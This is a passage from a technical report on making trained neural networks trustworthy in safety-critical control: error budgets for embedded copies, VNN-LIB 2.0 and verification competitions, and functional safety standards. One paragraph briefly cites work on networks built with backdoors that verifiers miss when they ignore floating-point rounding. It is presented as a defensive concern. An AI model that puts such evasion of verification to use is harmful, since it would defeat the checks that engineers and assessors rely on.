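A copy that matches at SL3 returns the same bits as the original, at least on the inputs that the engineers compare. They would then not need to allow for copying errors, but achieving such a match takes a lot of work. The engineers would have to find out how the training program carried out every calculation, including the effects of its compiler. For example, when a compiler runs out of registers, it moves an intermediate result to memory, which may round it. In C, a programmer can force this move every time, but first has to know that the original program did it. This work would apply to only one version of the training program, and new versions appear regularly. According to the team, an earlier project tried exact replication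 on an aircraft collision-avoidance network and found it laborious because so many parts were involved.

Alternatively, engineers could accept whatever the target hardware computes and repeat all the accuracy tests on it. If a test failed, they would have to find a way to correct the implementation.

### The error budget

The team's own method lies between these two. Its definition of semantics preservation requires the copy to implement the description and meet every accuracy limit that the trained model met, but not to produce the same outputs.

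The rule is easiest to derive for the maximum error. For one test sample, let *t* be the true value, *m* the output of the trained model and *c* the output of the copy. The distance from *c* to *t* cannot be longer than the detour through *m*:

|*c* − *t*| ≤ |*c* − *m*| + |*m* − *t*|

Since this holds for every sample, it also holds for the largest values. If *E* is the trained model's largest error, and ε is the largest difference between copy and model, the copy's largest error is at most *E* + ε. If the designer allows a maximum error of *R*, the copy is certain to comply when

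ε ≤ *R* − *E*

Suppose the valve network is allowed to differ from the operators' settings by at most 0.05, and the trained version differs by up to 0.03. The implementation can then differ from the trained version by up to 0.02. If the trained version already differs from the operators' settings by the full 0.05, only an exact copy is certain to pass.

Accuracy has several measures, and each gives its own budget. For the average absolute error the rule is the same subtraction. The engineers work out all the budgets and apply the smallest. (For the average signed error, or bias, the printed rule subtracts the maximum error where it should subtract the bias. The published results use the correct version.)

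The main practical advantage is that the second stage needs no true values. Finding a helicopter's true weight at a given moment requires reconstructing it from records, but the second stage only involves feeding both versions of the network the same input and comparing their outputs. A supplier could do this without knowing what the network is for.

### A weight estimator and a load model

The team tried the method on two helicopter networks. One estimates the aircraft's weight in flight from 20 quantities over a window of 16 samples. It consists of three bidirectional LSTM layers and a final weighted sum. An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer processes the samples in order and carries stored values from one to the next. A bidirectional LSTM layer also processes them in reverse. The other network estimates the loads on the aircraft and is a larger network with the same structure as the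 valve network.

The load model and the weight estimator were both trained in Keras, and the team exported them to ONNX. The ONNX files then had to be turned into C code for an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems. Two open-source generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, did this for the load model. The weight estimator uses the LSTM operator, which neither generator supports, and the team found no other generator that does. They rebuilt the estimator by hand in Ansys SCADE, a tool for designing safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that. Even for supported operators, the team had to adjust the exported file to suit each generator.

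The team tested the weight estimator on 4,288 samples. The trained model's largest error was 0.55 and the designer allowed 1.0, which left a budget of about 0.45. The tightest budget, 0.008, came from the coefficient of determination (R²), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. The trained model's R² was 0.841 and the designer required 0.83. For the load model, with 2,000 samples, the R² budget was 0.015.

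The table shows the largest difference between each copy and its trained model. FP means floating point, INT means integer, and the number after each is its width in bits. BF16 is a 16-bit format that keeps the range of 32-bit numbers but only eight significant binary digits.

| Arithmetic | Machine | Weight estimator (budget 0.008) | Load model (budget 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | server | 0.0000006 | not listed |
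| FP32 | server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| FP32 | embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| FP16 | server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| BF16 | server | 0.02, fails | 0.01, marked as failing |
| INT16 | server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| INT14 | server | 0.002 | 0.01, marked as failing |
| INT12 | server | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| INT10 | server | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

On the embedded processor, the difference in the weight estimator's output was less than a ten-thousandth of its budget. Such a small difference is also good evidence that the team rebuilt the LSTM layers correctly, since a wrong connection would almost certainly cause a much larger one. The comparison would also catch the swapped weights from the previous section, which ONNX's checker misses.

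Using 64-bit arithmetic brought almost no improvement over 32-bit. The trained model itself uses 32-bit arithmetic, and a more precise copy does not reproduce its rounding errors.

BF16's failure is unsurprising, because its neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so one rounding can use up half the weight estimator's error budget. Only the 32-bit versions ran on the embedded processor. The others ran on the server, in a version of ONNX's runtime that the team had modified for the purpose, so their results show the effect of the number format and not of a particular embedded processor.

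### Two odd rows and a gap in the derivation

The study marks BF16 and INT14 as failing for the load model, even though the difference it reports for both is 0.01, which is below the budget of 0.015. Rounding to one digit does not explain this, because any difference above 0.015 would round to at least 0.02. The table may contain a misprint, or the team may have truncated the values instead of rounding them.

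The budget is also less certain than it looks. For R² and several related measures, the derivation depends on a limit to the growth in mean squared error, which the team gives as ε² + 2ε|bias|. This limit can be too low because positive and negative errors cancel in the bias. For example, a model with errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on two test samples has a bias of 0 and a mean squared error of 0.01. If copying moves each output further from the correct value by ε = 0.01, the errors become +0.11 and −0.11 and the mean squared error rises to 0.0121. That is a rise of 0.0021, while the formula allows for only 0.0001.

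Replacing the bias with the average absolute error makes the formula safe. In the example, this gives exactly 0.0021. With the study's rounded figures, the tightest budget shrinks to about 0.003 for both networks. FP16 would be borderline for the weight estimator, and the two odd rows would be real failures, although nothing in the study suggests that the team marked them for this reason. The original formula is reasonable if the copying errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, which is plausible for rounding, but it doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case. The 32-bit results on the embedded processor stay within either budget by a factor of thousands.

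The budgets also depend on limits the designer supplied. If the designer had required an R² of 0.84 instead of 0.83, the team's formula would allow the weight estimator a difference of only about 0.001, and both FP16 and INT14 would fail. The study does not derive these limits from what a pilot or a maintenance engineer needs.

### Agreement on samples

The team compared the copies with the trained models only on the test samples. They acknowledge that this is not a proof for all inputs, and suggest that later work add either a mathematical bound on the accumulated rounding errors or a stated limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. They also doubt that EASA's guidance should limit this check to the test set, because data scientists choose that set to measure accuracy, not to expose implementation errors.

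Statistics alone gives a weak guarantee here. If none of 4,288 independent samples exceeds a limit, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,400 similar inputs do. At one calculation per second, that still permits about 60 exceedances a day. Samples from the same flight resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than independent samples would.

This is too pessimistic about rounding, which is unlikely to produce an error of 0.0000007 on thousands of inputs and then one of 0.01 on the next. A more realistic danger is an input that takes the calculation outside the conditions already tested, such as a sensor value so large that an exponential exceeds the range of the number format. Ordinary test data contain few such values. Because the comparison does not require knowing the correct outputs, engineers could easily add millions of artificial inputs, including impossible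 ones. The team did not do this in its experiments.

A faithful copy keeps the trained model's errors. The valve network leaves the valve 10 per cent open when the tank is full, and a perfect copy would do the same. In the weight estimator, the trained model's largest error is almost 800,000 times the difference that copying added. For networks like these in 32-bit arithmetic, copying is a minor source of error, provided someone has checked the copy.

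### From aircraft to plant controllers

An engineer who trains a network on a server and loads it into a PLC is making the same kind of transfer, and the error-budget rule is not specific to aircraft. For a network like the valve controller, rounding is rarely a concern. If the PLC sends the opening to the valve through a 12-bit output, the smallest step is about 0.00024, more than a thousand times the rounding difference calculated above. The lower-precision formats deserve more attention because small controllers may be faster with integers.

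Aircraft practice is less helpful where a network's output affects its next input. The helicopter networks only make estimates, so a recorded flight is a fair test of them. When a network controls a tank's valve, each command changes the level, which the network receives in the next scan. In a stable control loop, small deviations are corrected at the next reading. But if the valve can only be open or closed, a difference in the last digit of the output can switch it one scan earlier or later, and from then on the original network and the embedded copy receive different inputs. Engineers therefore need to run the copy with a simulated tank and check the level, as well as compare outputs on recorded data.

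Rounding errors can also build up in stored values. The weight estimator works on windows of 16 samples, whereas a PLC may keep a running value for years. If a program adds up a flow one litre at a time in a 32-bit REAL variable, the total stops at 16,777,216 because the format cannot represent the next whole number. This happens in hand-written programs too, and a test over a few thousand scans would not reveal it.

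For a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), there may be no correct valve setting to compare its output with. Engineers can still compare the copy with the model, but without a correct setting *E* is undefined, so they cannot get a budget by subtraction. They would have to derive it from the process, for example by disturbing the valve commands in a simulation by increasing amounts until the level breaks its limit. ED-324 leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans a report on what is missing for it by June 2027.

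Matching outputs also do not show that a PLC can finish running the network within its scan, and the study reports no execution times. Rebuilding an LSTM network by hand may be harder to justify for a plant, which may have only one tank of its kind, than for an aircraft maker, which can reuse the result across a whole fleet. This favours simple networks that existing generators support or that fit into a few lines of structured text.

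ED-324 applies to aircraft and air traffic equipment, so a plant cannot cite it as evidence for a SIL, but its restriction to less critical functions suits ordinary control with a separate shutdown. The division into two stages may be more useful in a plant than in a helicopter, because plants often stay in service longer than their controllers. If the engineers keep the model description, a large set of inputs and the trained model's outputs, they can move the network to a new PLC fifteen years later and repeat only the comparison.

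## VNN-LIB 2.0 and the proof of properties of neural networks

Comparing two versions of a network on a few thousand samples leaves almost all possible inputs untested. A network with only two inputs, each a 32-bit floating-point number between 0 and 1, has more than 10¹⁸ possible input pairs. Neural network verification tries to determine by proof whether a property holds for all of them, as model checking does for controller programs.

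The question given to a verifier must be a property, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. An example for the nine-number valve network is "if the level is at least 0.95, the valve opens by at most 35 per cent, whatever the outflow". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the first condition but breaks the second. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

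### Ranges, splits and lines

A tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, both between 0 and 1, is enough to show the main methods:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *y* is the distance between *a* and *b* and cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to derive this from the formula.

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it doesn't account for the two terms never both being positive.

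Splitting on the sign of *a* − *b* fixes this. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second term is zero and *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *a* is smaller, the first term is zero and *y* = *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

Each additional ReLU whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 of them give up to about a billion cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations are impossible, like the two positive terms above, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which puts it in the same class as many hard logic puzzles. One set of test problems in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, turns random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100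 yes/no variables, into small ReLU networks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution.

Verifiers can often postpone splitting by using straight lines instead of plain ranges. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this line to both terms gives

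*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the proof needs no split. But the line is loose at *z* = 0, where it allows 0.5 although ReLU gives 0. Such gaps accumulate from layer to layer. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now combine the two ideas. These tools compute linear bounds on a graphics processor, split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

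A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving the ranges of both *a* and *b* gives four boxes, and the verifier can then use plain ranges to prove that *y* is at most 1 in each box. This is practical for a controller with two inputs but infeasible for an image with 3,072, because halving every range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The valve network is even easier to verify. When the level is between 0.95 and 1, the network's first intermediate value is always 0 and its second is at most 0.6, whatever the outflow. The opening is therefore between 10 and 34 per cent, which proves the 35 per cent property.

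### From ACAS Xu to the 2025 competition

The field's oldest benchmark consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network takes five measurements of the encounter, such as distance and angles, and selects one of five pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software supplied the properties. One forbids "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first proof attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

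By 2025, ACAS Xu was among the smaller problems in VNN-COMP, where networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each question, and the limits in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
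| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |

Seven tools completed the competition, and the next table gives their results on its 16 main benchmarks. A tool that claimed a counterexample had to supply it, and the organisers ran the counterexample through the network. They counted wrong answers twice, once accepting only counterexamples that strictly violated the property and once also accepting those within a millionth of violating it. The first three columns use the strict rule.

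| Tool | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong, strict rule | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |

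With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN reached the maximum score of 1,600, so no other tool beat it on any of the 16 benchmarks. NeuralSAT settled about 95 per cent as many questions as α,β-CROWN. These figures aren't success rates for practical work, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the questions. For example, they removed CIFAR-100 images for which a basic method could already prove the property.

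SobolBox makes errors because it samples inputs and reports a property as safe if it finds no violation, a method its developer openly describes as unsound. The other tools are supposed to give proofs, so even a few errors are concerning. But the last column overstates the problem. If a tool correctly proves that *y* is at most 1, and another tool submits an input for which *y* is exactly 1, the tolerance turns the correct proof into an error.

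A zero in these columns is also weaker evidence than it seems. Where the tools disagreed, the organisers counted a proof as wrong only if another tool had produced a valid counterexample, so a false proof could pass if no tool found one. One benchmark contained hidden counterexamples to catch such cases, and the organisers are considering using known answers directly in future.

### What was wrong with VNN-LIB 1.0

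A competition like this needs a common language for the questions. The networks come as ONNX files and the properties are in VNN-LIB, whose first version had become the usual standard by the time its weaknesses were clear. Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. The paper *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which sets out the theory behind it, followed in May 2026 and lists four faults in version 1.0:

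- It had no formal syntax, so developers of verifiers implemented incompatible variants.
- It could describe only one network with one input tensor and one output tensor.
- It gave no way to state which kind of numbers the verifier should use.
- It had no semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem.

Version 2.0 has a grammar, and its developers provide a library that reads queries and checks their types. After a line with the version number, the 35 per cent property of the valve network looks like this:

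```
(declare-network valve
  (declare-input  tank    float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output opening float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= tank[0,0] 0.95))
(assert (<= tank[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= tank[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= tank[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> opening[0,0] 0.35))
```

The first four assertions limit the level and the outflow. The last one negates the property, because a query describes a counterexample. If the verifier reports that no input satisfies all five assertions, it has proved the property. If an engineer forgets to negate the property, the verifier will immediately return a "solution" that is an ordinary input on which the property holds.

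### Queries about two networks

Many useful properties compare two runs of a network. For the valve, a higher level should never lead to a wider opening if the outflow is the same. This takes two copies of the network, which version 2.0 allows (the limits on the ranges are left out here):

```
(declare-network valve
  (declare-input  lower  float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output first  float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network again
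  (equal-to valve)
  (declare-input  higher float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output second float32 [1,1]))

(assert (<= lower[0,0] higher[0,0]))
(assert (== lower[0,1] higher[0,1]))
(assert (> second[0,0] first[0,0]))
```

No input satisfies this query. Both weights on the level are negative and the weights on the two intermediate values are positive, so a higher level can only narrow the opening.

Version 1.0 required engineers to merge the two copies of the network into one ONNX file before verification, so the verifier checked a different file from the one they would install. The verifier also could not reuse results about one copy when analysing the other. The "equal-to" line now permits this reuse. A similar line marks networks that have the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

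VNN-LIB 2.0 seems to provide the tool that the Airbus Helicopters team lacked when it compared trained models with their embedded copies only on samples. A query could check whether any input makes the two outputs differ by more than the error budget. However, version 2.0 does not allow comparisons between numbers of different types, so a 16-bit copy has to convert its output to 32 bits first. It also requires both files to use the same ONNX operator set, which is awkward for a plant that wants to compare a new model with one from fifteen years earlier.

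### A definition with blanks for ONNX

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query was hard to define exactly because the query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX lacks a formal semantics and keeps changing. *VNN-LIB 2.0* solves this with a "network theory", a list of everything a model format has to define before a query about it makes sense. The list includes the number types, what counts as a valid model, how to do arithmetic and comparisons, and which mathematical function each model computes. VNN-LIB leaves these items undefined, and each ONNX operator set defines them. If a future operator set adds a number type, VNN-LIB itself does not have to change.

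Given the networks, a query is satisfiable if some inputs make all its assertions true at once.

The developers also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language and proof checker that rejects definitions that don't fit together. This is good evidence that the definition is internally consistent. It doesn't show that any verifier follows the definition, but people who want to prove that can start from the Agda version.

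The main weakness is that parts of ONNX remain unspecified, and SONNX's profile, which would cover a subset, is unfinished. Two ONNX runtimes can therefore return different results for ReLU of NaN, the value a failed gauge might deliver, and VNN-LIB inherits this ambiguity. The valve query avoids the ambiguity by excluding NaN, which fails the first assertion because, under the usual floating-point rules, it is not greater than or equal to anything. The proof therefore doesn't cover a failed gauge, and the PLC program has to catch that case before it calls the network.

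The query also relies on the PLC program to divide the gauge reading by 10, so that 0.95 means 9.5 metres. If someone later installs a gauge with a 12-metre range and changes the divisor to 12, a level of 9.5 metres reaches the network as 0.79, and at full outflow the valve opens by 91 per cent. The proof is still valid, but it now applies to levels above 11.4 metres, which the ten-metre tank cannot reach. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the gap between network inputs and physical quantities the embedding gap. Vehicle and CAISAR, two languages that sit on top of VNN-LIB, let engineers include such conversions in the specification.

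The developers of version 2.0 avoided excluding existing verifiers by letting a tool declare that it supports only queries about a single network, much as a PLC manufacturer declares which features of IEC 61131-3 it supports. Several leading teams have promised to adopt the new version. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon, and the VNN-LIB developers expected it to include benchmarks in the new format.

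### Proofs about real numbers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the PLC or processor that runs it rounds after almost every step. A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let *x* be between 1 and 3, and let the network compute

*h* = ReLU(*x* + 100,000,000), *y* = *h* − 100,000,000

Over the real numbers, *y* equals *x*, so a verifier can prove that *y* is at least 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where representable numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, *h* rounds to 100,000,000 and *y* is 0 for every input.

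Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but an attacker could choose them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. It also cites Jia and Rinard, who wrote a program that searches for floating-point counterexamples to proofs about real numbers. Counterexamples can also be unreliable. The organisers of VNN-COMP introduced their tolerance after finding some that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

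For a network with ordinary weights, a margin is usually enough to cover rounding error. The valve network opens the valve by at most 34 per cent when computed over the real numbers, and rounding changes the result by about a ten-millionth, so the 35 per cent property is safe in practice. If the limit were exactly 34 per cent, the proof would still succeed, but the PLC could exceed the limit in the last digit. To prove that the PLC stays within 35 per cent, an engineer also has to bound the rounding error for all inputs.

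In VNN-LIB 2.0, a safety assessor can see from the types in a query which kind of proof was requested. If the query uses types such as float32, the verifier has to respect their rounding. With the type "real", whoever writes the query explicitly permits idealised arithmetic and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

*TorchLean*, a system for defining networks in the proof language Lean, stores a network as a single graph and can evaluate that graph with real numbers, 32-bit floats, ranges or linear bounds. Statements about the network in real arithmetic and in 32-bit arithmetic therefore refer to the same graph.

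TorchLean also reduces the need to trust verifiers, which are large programs built for speed. An outside verifier can do the search and produce a certificate, which Lean then checks. For the network with inputs *a* and *b*, the certificate could consist of the line (*z* + 1)/2. The checker must confirm that the line lies on or above ReLU at −1 and 1, which is enough because ReLU is convex, and that the two lines add up to 1. Checking this is much less work than finding the line. A certificate for a hard problem with thousands of splits is longer, and checking it with exact arithmetic can be slow.

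The proof covers only the network as defined in Lean, so an engineer who copies the nine numbers into structured text still has to show that the copy and its compiler preserve the properties proved there.

### Proofs about the controller and the plant together

A limit on the valve opening is not yet a guarantee against overflow. For that, the proof has to include the tank.

The valve network is simple enough to do this by hand. Suppose the inlet and the outlet have the same capacity and the outflow *y* always stays above 10 per cent. At a level of 0.95 or more, the network opens the valve by exactly 10 per cent when *y* is at most 0.4. For a larger outflow, the opening is at most 0.4(*y* − 0.4) + 0.1, which is less than *y*. In both cases more fuel leaves than enters, so the level falls. If the level starts below 0.95, it therefore never exceeds 0.95 by more than the fraction of a millimetre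 it can rise within one scan.

Most plants have more variables and less convenient equations. For these, tools compute a reachable set, a region that contains every state the plant could be in at a given time. They start with a region of possible initial states and bound the network's outputs for it. Then they use the plant's equations to enclose every state it could reach until the next control step, and repeat. If the region never contains an unsafe state, the property holds for every initial state.

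*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, July 2026) reports a yearly comparison in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise control with a network of five layers of 20 neurons, updated ten times a second. The car starts between 79 and 100 metres behind another car, which suddenly brakes, and must keep a safe distance for five seconds.

CORA, which also took part in VNN-COMP, ran 23 variants of the benchmarks. It proved the property in 14, refuted it in seven and reached no answer in two. Some of its results:

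| Benchmark | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe distance for 5 s | proved | 3 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | reach and hold an altitude within 5 s | proved | 33 s |
| Robot, ordinary training | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | proved | 412 s |
| Robot, robust training | same | proved | 2 s |
| Pole on a cart | balance the pole after 8 s | proved for a smaller starting region | 227 s |
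| Airplane | stay within limits for 2 s | refuted | 7 s |
| Spacecraft docking | stay below a speed limit for 40 s | no answer | 95 s |

The main difficulty, as the docking result shows, is that every step adds some slack to the reachable set. The simulated flights looked stable, but over 40 seconds the slack grew until the set was useless. For the pole on the cart, CORA succeeded only after its users shrank each side of the starting region to 40 per cent, which, with four variables, left less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

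The results for the two robots are more encouraging. Their networks are the same size and perform the same task, but the developers trained one on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, and its proof was about 180 times faster. Developers who know in advance that a controller will need a proof can therefore make the proof much easier by choosing a suitable training method, which is more promising than waiting for faster verifiers.

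### Whether anyone can write the specification

Sceptics object that this effort goes into the wrong part of the problem. They argue that people train a network because they can't write down what it should do, so there is no property to prove.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) argues that specifying the function of a network that handles images or text is often impractical and perhaps impossible. For example, nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness, which is robustness to small changes in one given picture.

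Local robustness is precise, but it falls well short of what a safety engineer wants. It covers only small regions around listed images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, these regions correspond to moving a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Local robustness also doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and a robustness proof would be equally valid for an image they misclassify.

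Some researchers get around the missing definition by adding a second network that generates the pictures. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a camera image of a car at that distance. The verifier checks that the other network recovers roughly the right distance from the image. This is a real specification with five inputs, but it relies on the generator, and nobody has proved that the generator's pictures resemble what a camera would record.

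The objection is much weaker for controllers in a plant. The valve network has two inputs, both in physical units. The level can't be below zero or above the brim, the pump has a maximum flow, and a site rule may require the inlet to be closed above nine metres. An engineer can write all of this in a few lines. In a larger example, a VNN-COMP benchmark contains networks that predict how to run a power grid from up to 402 inputs, and its properties come directly from the limits on lines, generators and voltages.

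The properties engineers can write for a controller are still incomplete. The ten ACAS Xu properties define when certain advice is wrong, but they don't cover most encounters. For the tank, "never overflow" is easy to specify, while "keep the level steady without wearing out the valve" is a matter of degree that has to be tested. The CERN and GSI project also showed that requirements often have gaps, even when experts write them for ordinary programs. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a proof as complete validation, but it doesn't justify skipping the proof, because the rules people can write for a plant tend to include the ones that prevent accidents.

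The limits of the input region also need to be chosen carefully. A box that allows every combination of level and outflow is conservative, but it may include combinations that never occur, and a counterexample among those is a false alarm. If the engineer removes such combinations, the proof does not cover them if a blocked pipe or a faulty sensor later produces one.

### The plant model

A proof about the controller and the plant may not hold for the real plant if the equations for the plant are inaccurate. In the hand proof for the tank, the inlet and outlet had the same capacity. If the real inlet delivers 20 per cent more, an opening of 10 per cent lets in 12 per cent of that capacity. With an outflow of 11 per cent, the tank slowly fills to the brim. The proof ruled this out, even though it contains no mistake.

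The benchmarks used by Sasaki and colleagues idealise the plant. The pendulums have no friction, and the airplane has a mass of 1 and no separate aerodynamics. Only one of the 12 sets of equations, for a simple vehicle, contains a term for unknown disturbances, and it allows an error of 0.0001. The controllers receive the exact state of the plant, with no sensor noise. One of the four tools, immrax, models the network as updating its output continuously, whereas a PLC holds each output until the end of the next scan.

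The model can also include a person, as in a benchmark based on another aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the pilot may follow the network's advice with different accelerations. The aircraft must stay safe for every choice, but tools that can't check every choice may assume one fixed strategy. For one of the starting conditions, CORA proved that the aircraft avoids a near miss if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. It found a violation if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

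Engineers can protect a proof against such errors by using ranges instead of exact values in the model. The tank proof still holds for any inlet capacity up to 120 per cent of the outlet's, provided the outflow stays above 12 per cent instead of 10. Wider ranges make reachable sets grow faster, so the analysis of a plant with many uncertain quantities may give no answer, as with the docking spacecraft. The ranges also have to come from measurements, and a new pump or a fouled pipe can take the plant outside them years after the proof.

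## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440: functional safety rules for AI

Proofs, tests and comparisons between a network and its embedded copy all count as evidence. Functional safety standards set how much evidence is enough for a safety function by listing what a developer should produce for each SIL, so that an independent assessor can check it. The current edition of IEC 61508 assumes that people write the software.

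Two newer documents extend this approach to learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually called TR 5469, is a 73-page technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that builds on TR 5469, is still in preparation.

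### What IEC 61508 asks of software

IEC 61508 covers the life cycle of a safety function, from hazard analysis to decommissioning, and requires engineers to keep their work traceable throughout. If the hazard analysis for the tank requires the inlet to close at 9.6 metres, they must be able to trace that requirement to a part of the design, a line of code and a test. They can also trace backwards from the code to find lines that no requirement accounts for. When engineers modify the program, they identify the affected parts and verify them again.

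Part 3 of the standard, on software, has tables that grade techniques for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". At SIL 4, for example, it highly recommends MC/DC, a demanding kind of test coverage in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A developer who departs from a grade has to justify this to the assessor.

Statement coverage reveals little about a network. The nine-number valve network has three statements in structured text, and any test executes all of them. One test on an ordinary weekday therefore reaches 100 per cent statement coverage without revealing that the valve never closes completely.

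Part 3 also calls for a suitable, strongly typed programming language, a restricted subset of it at higher SILs, and compilers that are certified or have a good record in use. An annex of TR 5469 covers the tables row by row and describes the language rules as applicable to the software libraries that run a network but "very difficult" for the trained model.

Most other rows in the annex have the comment "Applicable to AI technology elements as well", which is too broad. For example, it appears beside the tracing of safety requirements to the software design, but the main text of TR 5469 explains that a trained model has no individual specification statements to trace, because the training data take their place. The two passages are compatible only because the annex is limited to components that existing standards already cover. Another row lists software without stored state as "not appropriate"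 for AI, which is hard to understand, since the valve network stores nothing between scans.

### The row on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in one row of its table on software architecture. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) quotes the grade at SIL 1 as "neither recommended nor not recommended". Sovrano and Masetti point out that the standard does not recommend AI from SIL 2 upwards. Part 7, which describes the techniques, is more positive. According to Becker and colleagues, section C.3.9 presents AI as a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults.

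The row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI that handles faults in a running system, a narrower scope than many summaries suggest. An example is software that detects a stuck level gauge and estimates the level from the pump flows instead. The row does not mention networks that control when the shutdown valve closes. Such a network would have more trouble meeting the requirements in the rows on traceability and programming languages, which apply to all software.

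The wording may change in the edition expected in early 2027. TR 5469 lists this row, and another on systems that reconfigure themselves while running, as under review for future editions of part 3.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for developing safety functions. It divides these uses into six usage levels. The tank examples in the table are not from TR 5469.

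| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | a network that triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | part of the safety system, cannot make such decisions | a network that reports a sluggish shutdown valve |
| B1 | development only, automated decisions possible | a tool that writes the shutdown program |
| B2 | development only, no automated decisions | a tool that suggests extra test cases |
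| C | outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | a network that controls the ordinary inlet valve |
| D | outside the safety function, with no influence because of separation | a network that forecasts fuel sales on another computer |

The technology class depends on how well engineers can establish the required safety properties. For Class I, existing standards are sufficient. For Class II, existing standards leave gaps that known additional methods can fill. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One component can include elements of different classes, such as a Class I software library that runs a Class II network.

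The level and the class together determine which rules apply. For Class I components, and for anything at level D, developers follow existing standards. For Class III at any other level, TR 5469 offers no solution. For Class II at levels A1 to C, it calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to put together from its later chapters. The table uses the same phrase for all five of these levels, so it doesn't show how much more evidence is needed for a network that triggers a shutdown than for a tool that suggests tests.

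TR 5469 presents the table only as an example. The table's footnotes restrict levels A1 to C to components that finish learning during development, and allow continued learning only at level D. The main text is less strict and calls only for very careful consideration before a system that keeps learning is used at levels A to C.

### Three components classified

The frozen valve network belongs at level C when it handles the tank's ordinary control. It cannot disable the separate shutdown, but it affects how often the shutdown has to act, and TR 5469 gives this as an example of indirect influence.

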